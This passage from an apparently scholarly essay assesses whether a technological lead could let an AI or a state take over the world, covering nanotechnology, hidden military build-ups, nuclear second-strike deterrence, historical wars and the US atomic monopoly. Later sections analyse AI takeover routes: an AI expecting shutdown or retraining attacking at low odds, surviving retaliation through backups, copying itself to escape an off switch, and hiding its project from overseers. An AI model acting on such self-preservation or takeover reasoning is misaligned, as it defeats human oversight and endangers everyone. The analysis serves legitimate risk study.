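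Protein prediction is weaker support than it seems, because the AI learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Knowing the laws also doesn't guarantee being able to apply them. The computation needed to solve the quantum equations exactly grows so fast with the number of electrons that chemists rely on approximations, and they need experiments to find where these fail. Simulation works better for large objects. In *RESET*, it matched the real outcome in 90% of trials on a robot that wasn't used to build the simulation, but the task was picking up objects, which is much easier to model than chemistry.

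The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that the machines themselves couldn't work. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to guide many atoms at once, and its "fingers", also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes carry out precise chemistry without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. The physicist Richard Jones added that, at this scale, molecules constantly jostle one another and surfaces cling together. Cells exploit these effects, which would hinder tiny versions of rigid gears and bearings. Drexler's designs would avoid some of the jostling by operating in a vacuum.

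In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would eventually be, and recommended experiments. The objections don't prove it impossible, and a superintelligence might find a design that neither side has considered. But the claim that the technology would work after little or no testing has the least support. Pimpale treats nanotechnology as otherwise decades or centuries away, and Davidson and MacAskill place atomic precision in the last phase of the industrial explosion. A takeover that depended on atomic precision would need a much larger lead than one that depended on better drones.

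### Whether a build-up can stay hidden

If production takes years, rivals have years to notice it. The Manhattan Project kept whole cities secret from the American public, but Soviet spies still got in, and that was before satellites could photograph the plants. A modern build-up would also show up in electricity use and orders for machine tools. Rivals that notice may attack before the build-up is finished, for the same reason that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect them to consider striking data centres.

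Noticing a factory is easier than knowing what it is for. The same robots can make houses or weapons, and American car factories switched to making military vehicles in the Second World War. A leader could therefore build up its industry openly, selling useful products and sharing some of the profits, and only later convert it to making weapons. Ford recently took eight to ten months to convert one plant from petrol to electric vehicles, so a late conversion might still give rivals some warning.

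Software is the easiest technology to produce and hide. Pimpale notes that a cyberweapon needs only a computer, while a biological weapon needs a laboratory and a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Software can also improve existing machines, including the roughly 16 million drones manufactured in 2025. But the AI itself still depends on data centres, which are large and easy to find.

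Ukraine's wartime drone industry started in workshops and helped raise production to more than 2 million small attack drones a year. Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones of all kinds a year within three years of a surge in demand. Workshops are easier to hide and harder to destroy than one large plant, but millions of drones still need motors, batteries and storage space. Biological agents need far less space because they reproduce.

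Turning designs into working machines is hardest in heavy industry. Warships, missile defences, chip factories and plants for nuclear material take years to build, on large sites with many suppliers, and one missing component can hold up the rest. A state might protect such sites with its existing armed forces. A company could hardly build one without its government finding out, and an AI acting alone would first need land, money and people willing to do the work.

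## How large a technological lead wins

The fifth premise is that the technological lead would be enough to defeat all opposition, including nuclear powers. Even if the side with the lead has kept its inventions secret and built them in quantity, whether it wins depends on the opponent. Armies without nuclear weapons have sometimes collapsed against a better-equipped enemy, but a country with a few dozen nuclear missiles might hold off an opponent that is ahead of it in everything else.

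### The thirty-year claim

Kokotajlo's estimate that conquering the world would take a lead of about 30 ordinary years comes from history. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one state could have taken over the entire world of 30 years earlier. To compare armies from different decades, he borrows the Elo ratings that chess players use. If one side has d more points than the other, then:

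chance of winning = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A difference of 400 points gives the stronger side a 91% chance of winning. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 rated about 400 points above Poland, and that Poland rated at least 400 above Luxembourg. In 1941 the Axis powers were perhaps 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them a 15% chance of winning. He thinks that if the whole of 1939 Germany had appeared in 1910, it would have rated about 400 points above the rest of the world combined.

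His main examples are ships and aircraft. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. By "obsolete" he means that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, he writes, only ammunition would limit how many older planes the newer side could shoot down.

In the American Civil War, ironclad warships had an overwhelming advantage over wooden ships but very little over an enemy that had ironclads too. At Hampton Roads in March 1862, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden warships in an afternoon. The next day the Union's ironclad, the *Monitor*, fought it to a draw.

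But sea and air battles are favourable cases for the claim. A surface fleet or a squadron has few places to hide, and beating it doesn't capture any land. Running out of ammunition is a serious problem for an army trying to conquer the world, especially if nobody else can make its shells or spare parts. Kokotajlo also sends back in time all of 1939 Germany, with about 80 million people and one of the world's largest economies, along with its tanks. A company with a few thousand advanced drones would have neither that population nor that economy.

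A 400-point advantage also leaves one chance in 11 of losing. Delaney calls an advantage "decisive" only if the chance of failure is negligible. If one in a hundred counts as negligible, the leader would need an advantage of about 800 points.

The claim is most plausible for the period before other countries had large nuclear arsenals. The United States of 1980 could probably have conquered the world of 1950, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of atomic bombs. The United States of 2025 could not have conquered the world of 1995, despite having better aircraft, drones and sensors, because Russia in 1995 had thousands of nuclear warheads on missiles and submarines. The American system for defending the country against long-range missiles had 44 interceptors in 2025. Kokotajlo claims only that there were "several occasions", so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that a 30-year lead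 is no longer enough.

### Converting months into years

Kokotajlo's scenario ends with one project six months ahead of its nearest rival. He equates this with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at the speeds he assumes, 10 to 100 times normal, six months equals 5 to 50 ordinary years. A lead of 15 to 150 years would require progress at 30 to 300 times the normal speed.

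| Pace of progress | Value of a six-month lead | Lead needed to be 30 ordinary years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 5 ordinary years | 3 years |
| 30 times | 15 ordinary years | 1 year |
| 60 times | 30 ordinary years | 6 months |
| 100 times | 50 ordinary years | about 16 weeks |
| 300 times | 150 ordinary years | about 5 weeks |

The difference matters most at the low end. Fifteen years of progress at the normal pace can be a large advantage in war, but countries routinely fight each other with equipment five years apart. On the corrected figures, a six-month lead reaches Kokotajlo's threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster than normal. The table also assumes that the follower stays six months behind at the new pace, although leads measured in time usually shrink when everyone speeds up.

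### Five wars

Real wars are a less precise test than hypothetical ones, because the better-armed side was rarely 30 years ahead in everything. The figures below are historians' estimates, and those for the weaker side are especially uncertain.

| War or battle | Better-armed side | Its dead | Opponent | Opponent's dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adwa, 1896 | Italy, about 18,000 | 6,000–7,000 | Ethiopia, about 100,000 | 4,000–7,000 |
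| Omdurman, 1898 | Britain and Egypt, about 26,000 | about 50 | Mahdist state, about 50,000 | 10,000–12,000 |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | United States, up to 543,000 | 58,000 | North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, several hundred thousand | up to 1.1 million |
| Gulf War, 1991 | American-led coalition, about 795,000 | about 240 | Iraq, several hundred thousand | a few thousand to 100,000 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | United States and allies, up to 140,000 | about 3,600 | Taliban, tens of thousands | more than 50,000 |

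The Battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, was the kind of victory Kokotajlo has in mind. The British and Egyptian troops had machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats. Most of the Mahdists had spears, swords or old rifles, and they charged across open ground in daylight. They lost more than 200 men for every soldier they killed.

Fifteen years earlier, in 1883, the same movement had wiped out an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men under a British officer, William Hicks, even though that army also had modern rifles, artillery and machine guns. Hicks's men were short of water and deep in unfamiliar country by the time they fought. Better weapons gave the Egyptians a chance of a one-sided victory, but they lost it through poor leadership and supply.

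Italy lost at Adwa partly because it no longer had a large technological lead. The Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from European dealers and governments, including Italy's. The Italian brigades also lost touch with one another during a night march through the mountains, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. Adwa is therefore weak evidence against the thirty-year claim, but it is good evidence that an opponent can catch up by buying weapons it couldn't have invented.

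The Gulf War was nearly as one-sided as Omdurman, although the technological gap was much smaller. Iraq's best tanks were a Soviet design from the early 1970s. The main American tank dated from the mid-1980s and had thermal sights that worked through darkness and blowing sand. In tanks, at least, the coalition was only 10 to 15 years ahead. A six-month lead would be equivalent if technology advanced at 20 to 30 times the normal pace. Conquest therefore seems much easier than Kokotajlo supposed, unless something besides technology explains why the war was so one-sided.

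### Skill and technology in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that neither better technology nor Iraqi incompetence could account for this alone, and that each had multiplied the other's effects.

Many Iraqi crews had parked their tanks behind piles of sand instead of digging them into the ground. The piles didn't stop American shells and made the tanks easier to find. Iraqi units also failed to post lookouts far enough ahead, so attacks caught some crews outside their vehicles. An army with older technology might have been unable to exploit some of these mistakes, but American gunners could exploit nearly all of them from long range.

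Biddle's evidence came partly from comparing coalition units. Some US Marines fought in older tanks or lightly armoured vehicles and still suffered very few losses, which is hard to explain by technology alone. He also used computer simulations of the tank battle of 73 Easting. Simulated American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis prepared their positions properly, even though both sides' equipment was unchanged. They also rose when the Americans kept their skill but lost some of their technology.

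A year later, critics objected in the same journal that simulations of one battle couldn't explain a whole war, and that weeks of bombing had broken many Iraqi soldiers' will to fight before the ground attack began. They also argued that if Marines with older equipment won so easily, the difference in skill might have been enough without the new technology. Biddle replied that thousands of Iraqi armoured vehicles had survived the bombing, and that some Republican Guard units fought back hard and still did almost no damage.

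Biddle seems to have the stronger argument about technology's limits, even if one simulated battle can't show exactly how much skill mattered. His study of the fighting in Afghanistan in 2002 also supports his view. American aircraft and drones searched one small area intensively before an operation there, but found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions that troops eventually discovered. The fighters had hidden and dug in well.

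Kokotajlo's ratings give each army a single number, which is a problem because the same technological lead can produce a rout against a careless enemy and a long fight with heavy losses against a careful one. An AI might narrow that difference by inventing sensors that find even well-hidden troops. But James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, guesses that once several states have advanced AI, it will favour defenders in conventional war. Attackers have to cross ground, where better surveillance and targeting expose them. He expects the first states to use such technology to make mostly limited gains, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh.

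That seems too cautious for a leader whose enemies have nothing comparable. If a gap of 10 to 15 years could produce the result of 1991, a leader 20 or 30 years ahead would probably defeat most non-nuclear armies in open battle, provided it had enough machines and used them competently.

### Winning battles and ruling afterwards

Defeating an army is only part of a takeover. In 2001 a few hundred American special forces and intelligence officers, with air power and local militias, drove the Taliban out of Kabul in about five weeks. The United States and its allies stayed for 20 years and lost far fewer soldiers than the Taliban did, but the Taliban recaptured Kabul while the last foreign troops were still leaving.

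Vietnam followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. American forces won most of the big battles and killed several times as many soldiers as they lost. They withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later. Even the Gulf War left Saddam Hussein in power, since the coalition's aim was to free Kuwait. When American troops overthrew him in 2003, they reached Baghdad in three weeks and then fought an insurgency for eight years.

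None of these wars shows what the United States could have done without restraint. It didn't invade North Vietnam, partly because it feared that China would enter the war. In Afghanistan, the Taliban could retreat into Pakistan. American voters also grew tired of both wars. An AI indifferent to casualties or public opinion would not face all of these limits.

The AI would still need to watch people and stop them from rebelling. A common rule of thumb among military planners is that suppressing an insurgency takes 20 soldiers or police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 164 million for a world of 8.2 billion people. Building one robot to replace each of them would take 16 to 33 years at the rates Denain and Rivière think plausible for 2030. Automated surveillance or an industrial explosion might greatly reduce that time.

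A leader could also aim for less, since by Pimpale's test an actor needs only to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own. That would mean controlling data centres, chip factories and weapons plants, which are far fewer and easier to guard than villages. The United States tried to build a new state in Afghanistan, but a leader that wanted only to keep its rivals weak could destroy their most important sites and withdraw, attacking again whenever they rebuilt. If a rival had nuclear weapons, though, the leader would have to survive retaliation for the first attack.

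### Why a second strike can cancel a lead

Until nuclear weapons existed, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Fearon, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons removed this requirement. A state can lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities, as long as some of its nuclear weapons survive. This ability to retaliate after an attack is called second-strike capability.

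Nuclear weapons can do a lot to protect a weak country, as North Korea shows. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before 1945, such a country could hardly have resisted a determined great power without a strong ally. Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and the enormous American arsenal has not given the United States much ability to coerce it.

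Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may outbid the side with better weapons. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, make a related case against theorists who want the United States to seek a larger or more advanced nuclear arsenal for strategic advantage.

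In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries and project power widely while their nuclear deterrents remained intact. Next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure might provide this. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overturn the nuclear balance and control its rivals' fate, which would take something like a way to find every hidden submarine or a defence that stopped every missile.

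Only a strategic monopoly clearly amounts to a takeover. Subnuclear dominance could still give a leader enormous power, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and the leader might overpower any other state that no nuclear ally would defend. But China or Russia could keep developing its own technology and threaten to retaliate if anyone tried to stop it. Hendrycks and his co-authors call undermining mutual assured destruction "a high bar" in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about their strategy.

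*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that the improvement would have to be sudden, or rivals would have time to catch up or interfere.

### What would have to fail

For a second strike to work, a country's weapons must survive an attack, and someone must be able and willing to order their use. The retaliation must also reach the attacker and destroy something it values. An attacker can prevent a second strike by making any one of these conditions fail, but the failure must be almost complete.

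Nuclear powers have spent decades making it difficult for an attacker to destroy their ability to retaliate. They hide missiles on submarines and, in Russia and China, on trucks that can move between concealed positions. Commanders have underground bunkers, aircraft and several separate communications networks. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is lost. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, meant to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the country's leadership.

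A technological leader might instead target a nuclear rival's will to retaliate, weakening the rival in small steps, none of them serious enough to justify a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody can predict which step would provoke a government to retaliate. Persuasion by a superhuman AI might help, but then the attacker would no longer be relying on technology alone.

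### The case that AI could defeat a second strike

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming attack has always been physically possible but prohibitively expensive. The attacker would need large networks of satellites and underwater drones to track hidden forces, accurate weapons to strike them, and interceptors to stop whatever survived. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state far ahead in AI could then afford several of these projects at once, while its rival still paid the old prices.

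Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can always add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. In his example, AI reduces the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, so defence becomes cheaper than attack.

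That is a hundredfold reduction, though, and he predicts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The leader could still win by spending more, but would have no cost advantage.

Even a tenfold cost reduction looks optimistic on Pimpale's evidence. At two American rocket companies, research and development account for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales for 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, spending would fall to between 31% and 51% of the original total, a two- to threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the remaining costs, which include materials, welding and launch operations, by 68% to 80%. Pimpale expects some of these further cuts because production also involves office work and because many components are expensive mainly to develop and test. He assumes no progress in robotics,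 so cheap robot labour could reduce costs further.

Missile defence would be easier if a first strike had already destroyed most of the enemy's weapons. The LessWrong post estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one of North Korea's newest long-range missiles, because most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world at launch. If ten such missiles survived and were launched together from the same area, the number might be around 16,000. That many interceptors would cost $160 billion at $10 million each, or $1.6 billion at $100,000 each. Faster missiles would require many more interceptors. The first strike and the missile defence therefore have to work together, since the defence might cope with a few surviving missiles but probably not with hundreds.

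The speed of AI research is a better argument than its effect on costs. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that earlier weapons arrived slowly enough for rivals to adapt. If the United States had acquired modern missiles in the mid-1950s, before the Soviet Union had nuclear submarines, both sides would have been tempted to strike first. If a leader worked at ten times the old pace, its rival would have little time to design and build a new class of submarine.

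Deterrence has weakened before. Winter-Levy says the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending and repeated the warning 17 years later, though no government has tested their claim.

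### The case that it could not do so reliably

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could make submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, but they doubt that any state could find and destroy all of them at once. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, makes the same point about a strike that is 95% effective, which would leave China with about 30 of its roughly 600 warheads.

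A strike is less likely to succeed completely when it has many separate targets. If an attacker has an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each of 300 targets, it has only a 74% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, it would need about a 99.997% chance with each target. In practice the chances would not be independent. A method that worked on one submarine would probably work on others, but one hidden flaw could make the whole attack fail.

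Rivals would also respond. They could build decoys, cover roads with netting, interfere with sensors or move their launchers more often. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI. Fearon adds that countries could put missile submarines in large inland lakes, where foreign navies can't follow them. If missile defence became nearly perfect, they could look for ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles.

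Countermeasures reduce the advantage of speed but don't remove it. A government can put up netting in days, but it can't replace a submarine fleet in a year or two. But the leader also needs time to build its satellites and drones, and its rival may notice the buildup. 80,000 Hours' guests say a very fast takeoff could change their conclusions, which is reasonable because their argument relies heavily on rivals having time to adapt.

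Fearon also proposes limits on what even a superintelligence could do. For example, if a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI can't know the result in advance. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining the data needed to find every hidden weapon may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. But an attacker could benefit from a good approximation, even if finding every weapon with certainty is intractable.

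Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can settle the matter. They suggest that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers this kind of argument by saying that if an AI can have any ability the laws of physics allow, there is nothing left to discuss. Both have a point. Human experts can't rule out a method they haven't thought of, which is a reason to be uncertain about the fifth premise but not evidence that it is true.

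An attacker would also need to trust its technology before using it. It could test individual satellites, drones and interceptors, but not the whole attack, because a rehearsal against real submarines and command networks might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

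Governments sometimes use untested weapons. The United States dropped its first uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test because its designers were confident it would work. But a failed disarming strike could lead to retaliation that destroys dozens of American cities, a far greater loss than the uranium and the secret America would have lost if the Hiroshima bomb had failed.

The doubts apply most strongly to the largest arsenals. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use the time deterrence gives it to improve its defences. Russia has more warheads but little ability to compete in AI, so its position might weaken. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and fewer ways to hide them. An AI attempting a takeover would have to deal with every nuclear power, and a strike on one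 would warn the rest.

### The American monopoly

From August 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it didn't conquer the world, either because it couldn't or because it chose not to.

For most of the time that only the United States had atomic bombs, it probably couldn't have used them to take over the world. It had about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It had only a few dozen bombers able to carry them, and specialists needed about two days to assemble each bomb. One participant in Katja Grace's reading group suggested that the United States could have achieved world domination by quickly attacking Soviet cities and then rapidly producing more bombs. Another replied that Stalin would have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

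American officers reached much the same conclusion as the second commenter. In May 1949, when the United States had well over 100 atomic bombs, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. It did not expect the attack to force a Soviet surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

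The nuclear monopoly didn't even let the United States dictate terms. In June 1948 the Soviet Union began an 11-month blockade of West Berlin, although it had no atomic bomb. The Western powers supplied the city by air and did not use nuclear weapons.

American leaders also knew too little about their rival to stop it from catching up. In September 1949, after the Soviet test but before they had confirmed it, American intelligence analysts still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely arrive in mid-1953. That four-year error left the government poorly placed to destroy the programme just before it produced a bomb. An AI with better surveillance might not make that mistake.

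In the early 1950s, limited capability became less of an obstacle to an American attack on the Soviet Union. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union still had few ways of reaching American territory. Some American officers wanted to attack while they had the advantage. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its war college, after he publicly said that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear programme in a week if ordered to. President Truman's government had already rejected preventive war as policy, and Eisenhower was also reluctant to start one.

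The reason the United States did not turn its nuclear lead into world domination seems to have changed over time. Before 1949 it had the only atomic bombs, but too few to win. A few years later it had many more, and its adversary could hardly strike back, but its leaders were unwilling to kill tens of millions of people. The monopoly is good evidence that a new invention can fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage until its owner builds it in quantity. It is much weaker evidence of what someone willing to kill on that scale would have done in 1953.

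### An AI that does not fear losses

Another member of the reading group illustrated Bostrom's point about risk with a gamble that offered the United States a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. The United States would probably have refused, but an AI with no moral rules that cared mainly about a very large future prize might accept.

If world domination is worth 1, total defeat 0 and the present situation v, an actor that cares only about the average outcome should attack when its chance of winning is greater than v. A government that is fairly satisfied with the world might put v at 0.95 and attack only if it were more than 95% sure of winning. An AI that expected people to shut it down or retrain it might put v at 0.1 and attack if its chance of winning were above 10%. How hard an AI is to deter therefore depends partly on what it expects to happen if it does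 nothing.

Retaliation might also hurt an AI less. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI could accept losing 99% of its own side if that eliminated its enemies, because it could restore lost copies from backups and rebuild. The post's author agreed that actors who can recover easily need a smaller advantage before they are willing to strike. An AI acting for itself would also have no cities to lose. A state that wanted to retaliate might not know whom to attack, or might find the AI running in data centres on the state's own territory.

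But a backup is useless without a computer to run it. A nuclear war would destroy power stations and chip factories and kill the people who operate them. Until machines could maintain and rebuild this infrastructure without human help, an AI that started such a war might destroy its own means of survival. It would have a practical reason to avoid the war even if it cared nothing for human lives. That reason would disappear once it had a dispersed industry that robots could run alone. Building that industry would take at least several years at the growth rates Binder estimates.

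An AI willing to suffer retaliation would find an attack worthwhile at lower odds of success, but it would still need a large enough technological lead to win. If retaliation destroyed 99% of its machines, it would have to defeat every surviving army with the remaining 1%, and its enemies would no longer have any reason to hold back.

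## Other skills a takeover needs

Better weapons can win battles, but a takeover involves much more than fighting. The sixth premise is that the holder of the technology could manage the rest even if its other skills were no better than ordinary.

To test whether superior technology alone would be enough, imagine an AI that is better at inventing than the rest of the world but bargains, plans, keeps secrets and manages people only about as well as a competent professional. It can run many copies of itself, so it can do what a well-run organisation does. To take over the world, it would have to get resources and workers, keep control of its inventions, avoid or survive opposition, direct a campaign, and govern afterwards. At each stage it could try to use an invention in place of a skill it lacks.

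### Getting resources and workers

An AI that is superhuman only at inventing technology starts with ideas, but it also needs money, materials and someone to do physical work. An AI with superhuman persuasion could talk people into helping, and one with superhuman hacking skill could steal the money. The inventing AI can do neither, but it may not have to, because it could sell its inventions. People would buy a battery that held ten times as much energy as current ones, even from an unpersuasive seller.

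Katja Grace's reading group discussed how one of Bostrom's six superpowers could lead to others. An AI with a superpower in technology research and a basic ability to deal with the economy could turn its research into wealth. Wealth and ordinary persuasion would let it hire human AI researchers, who could make it more intelligent, and greater intelligence might supply whatever skills it still lacked. If every step worked, the AI would eventually gain the other five superpowers.

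Each step still relies on ordinary skills, and each gives somebody a chance to stop the process:

| Conversion | Ordinary skills it uses | Who could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventions into money | Selling, contracts, accounting | The AI's owner, courts, competitors who copy |
| Money into workers | Hiring, managing, keeping secrets | Employees, police, regulators |
| Workers into robots | Running factories and supply chains | Governments, suppliers |
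| Research into an AI with the missing skills | Judging and controlling the new AI | The first AI's owner, or the new AI itself |

Selling inventions is probably the easiest step, but it only helps if the AI can keep what it earns. Grace argues that people get most of their power from taking part in a society, and that each person's share depends on their job, their rights and whether anyone listens to them. An AI might have no such position. If the law doesn't let it own property, its owners will get the money from its inventions. It could still gain a little influence through its work, but far less than it would need to finance a robot factory. In Grace's example, an AI that writes advertisements slips in material that slightly furthers its own goals.

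Grace also doubts that intelligence brings much power by itself. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and elephants do not rule gnats despite being much more intelligent. Bostrom, by contrast, argues that a small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) replies that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

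These comparisons are a stronger objection to claims about intelligence in general than to claims about the AI in the thought experiment. No elephant has invented anything, and a person with an IQ of 130 buys the same technology as everyone else. An AI that out-invented humanity would have technology that nobody else could buy. Grace accepts that a group of AIs more capable than a large number of people could make great progress. The point about position in society is harder to answer, because an inventor without legal rights needs a person to sign contracts on its behalf, and that person could keep the money. Better technology can largely replace persuasion and hacking at this stage, but only for an AI that can own property or has a reliable partner who can.

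### Keeping control of its inventions

An AI project that got rich from its inventions could have that wealth taken from it. In Grace's reading group, one member suggested that an AI project could steal from the rest of the world instead of outproducing it. Paul Christiano answered that this would work only if the project were better at theft than everyone else. He thought AI looked more suited to productive work than to war, which also takes large investments in personnel and equipment. He therefore expected a dominant firm to have its assets confiscated.

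Christiano allowed for an exception if the importance of different resources changed abruptly, for example if AI research went from a small part of the economy to most of it. A company's share of the world's resources could then jump from 0.01% to 90%, perhaps before anyone thought to intervene. He thought this was fairly unlikely, and that clearer communication could make it even less likely. Even if the company did own most of the world's wealth, governments would still have the soldiers. The company would be most vulnerable after its inventions became visible and before its machines could defend it, and building those machines could take years.

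The scientists who developed the atomic bomb had very little control over it. In June 1945 seven of them at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, tried to influence how the government would use it. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area first. It warned that the bomb could not remain a secret American weapon for more than a few years, and that an arms race would follow unless countries agreed on international control.

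Their advice came too late, because a government committee had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). When James Franck took the scientists' report to Washington, officials falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was away. Franck left it with an assistant, and Stimson may never have seen it. Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main author, later recalled feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

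The government did listen to the Scientific Panel, a group of four more senior scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer, but they did not claim the right to decide either. The panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) supported direct military use and added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and no special competence in the political and military problems it raised.

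The government could ignore the Chicago scientists because it owned the factories, the uranium and the bombers. Once the bombs existed, aircrews could drop them without a physicist's consent. This is good evidence that inventing a decisive weapon doesn't give the inventor control over it. It is weaker evidence about what an inventor who tried to take control could achieve, because the scientists disagreed with one another, most were loyal to a country at war, and none of them tried to seize a bomb. An AI that wanted control might design machines that only it could operate or repair, which would make it harder to ignore.

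The AI's owner could still turn off its computers. Davis recommends giving any machine that might try to preserve itself an off switch that it can't block, and he thinks this would be very easy. He seems too confident, since an AI that had copied itself elsewhere would survive the loss of one machine. But to do that, it would have to hack other computers or get people to help, and the AI in the thought experiment is no better than ordinary at either.

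### Avoiding or surviving opposition

An AI with ordinary skill at concealment would have trouble keeping a large project secret. If the project employs 100 people, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of revealing its purpose, the chance that the secret lasts three years is about 5%. With ten people the chance is about 74%, so replacing workers with robots would help a great deal. But people would have to build the first robots, so the AI would need the most human helpers when it was least able to defend itself.

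An AI could instead work in the open and try to win people's trust. Grace considers lack of trust a serious handicap for AI, because people don't understand AI systems well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. An employer might therefore prefer a person with simpler software even if the AI did the job slightly better. Davis adds that manipulating people requires a good understanding of what they consider right, so an AI that came across as completely amoral would be very bad at it. An AI with ordinary social skills would have that understanding, but its opponents would have it too.

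Inventions alone could earn an AI some trust. People would probably think well of an AI that had cured several diseases, even if it was dull to talk to, but they would be less comfortable if it also designed weapons. Success could also attract unwanted attention. A member of the reading group imagined a hedge fund with a secret AI that was superhuman at trading and at breaking into computers. Competitors would notice the fund's profits at once, and investigators would soon expose the AI, before it had learned to influence politicians or generals. The example assumes that the AI learns to deal with people slowly, but it shows how one exceptional skill can expose an AI that lacks the others.

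If the AI could no longer hide or rely on people's trust, it would have to defend itself. Better technology would help most directly here, provided the AI had already built enough machines. Technology is therefore a poor substitute for winning people over early in a takeover, but a good one later.

### Directing a campaign

A takeover requires deciding which opponent to confront first, when to reveal a new weapon and when to stop. Sensors, simulations and better communications can improve those decisions, but William Hicks's defeat in Sudan shows that an army can waste better weapons. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are a more useful test of whether superior technology is enough, because small forces with better weapons brought down large empires.

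Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he had overthrown the Aztec empire, which had several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) adds the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. By 1513 Afonso had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against enemies who sometimes had more cannon.

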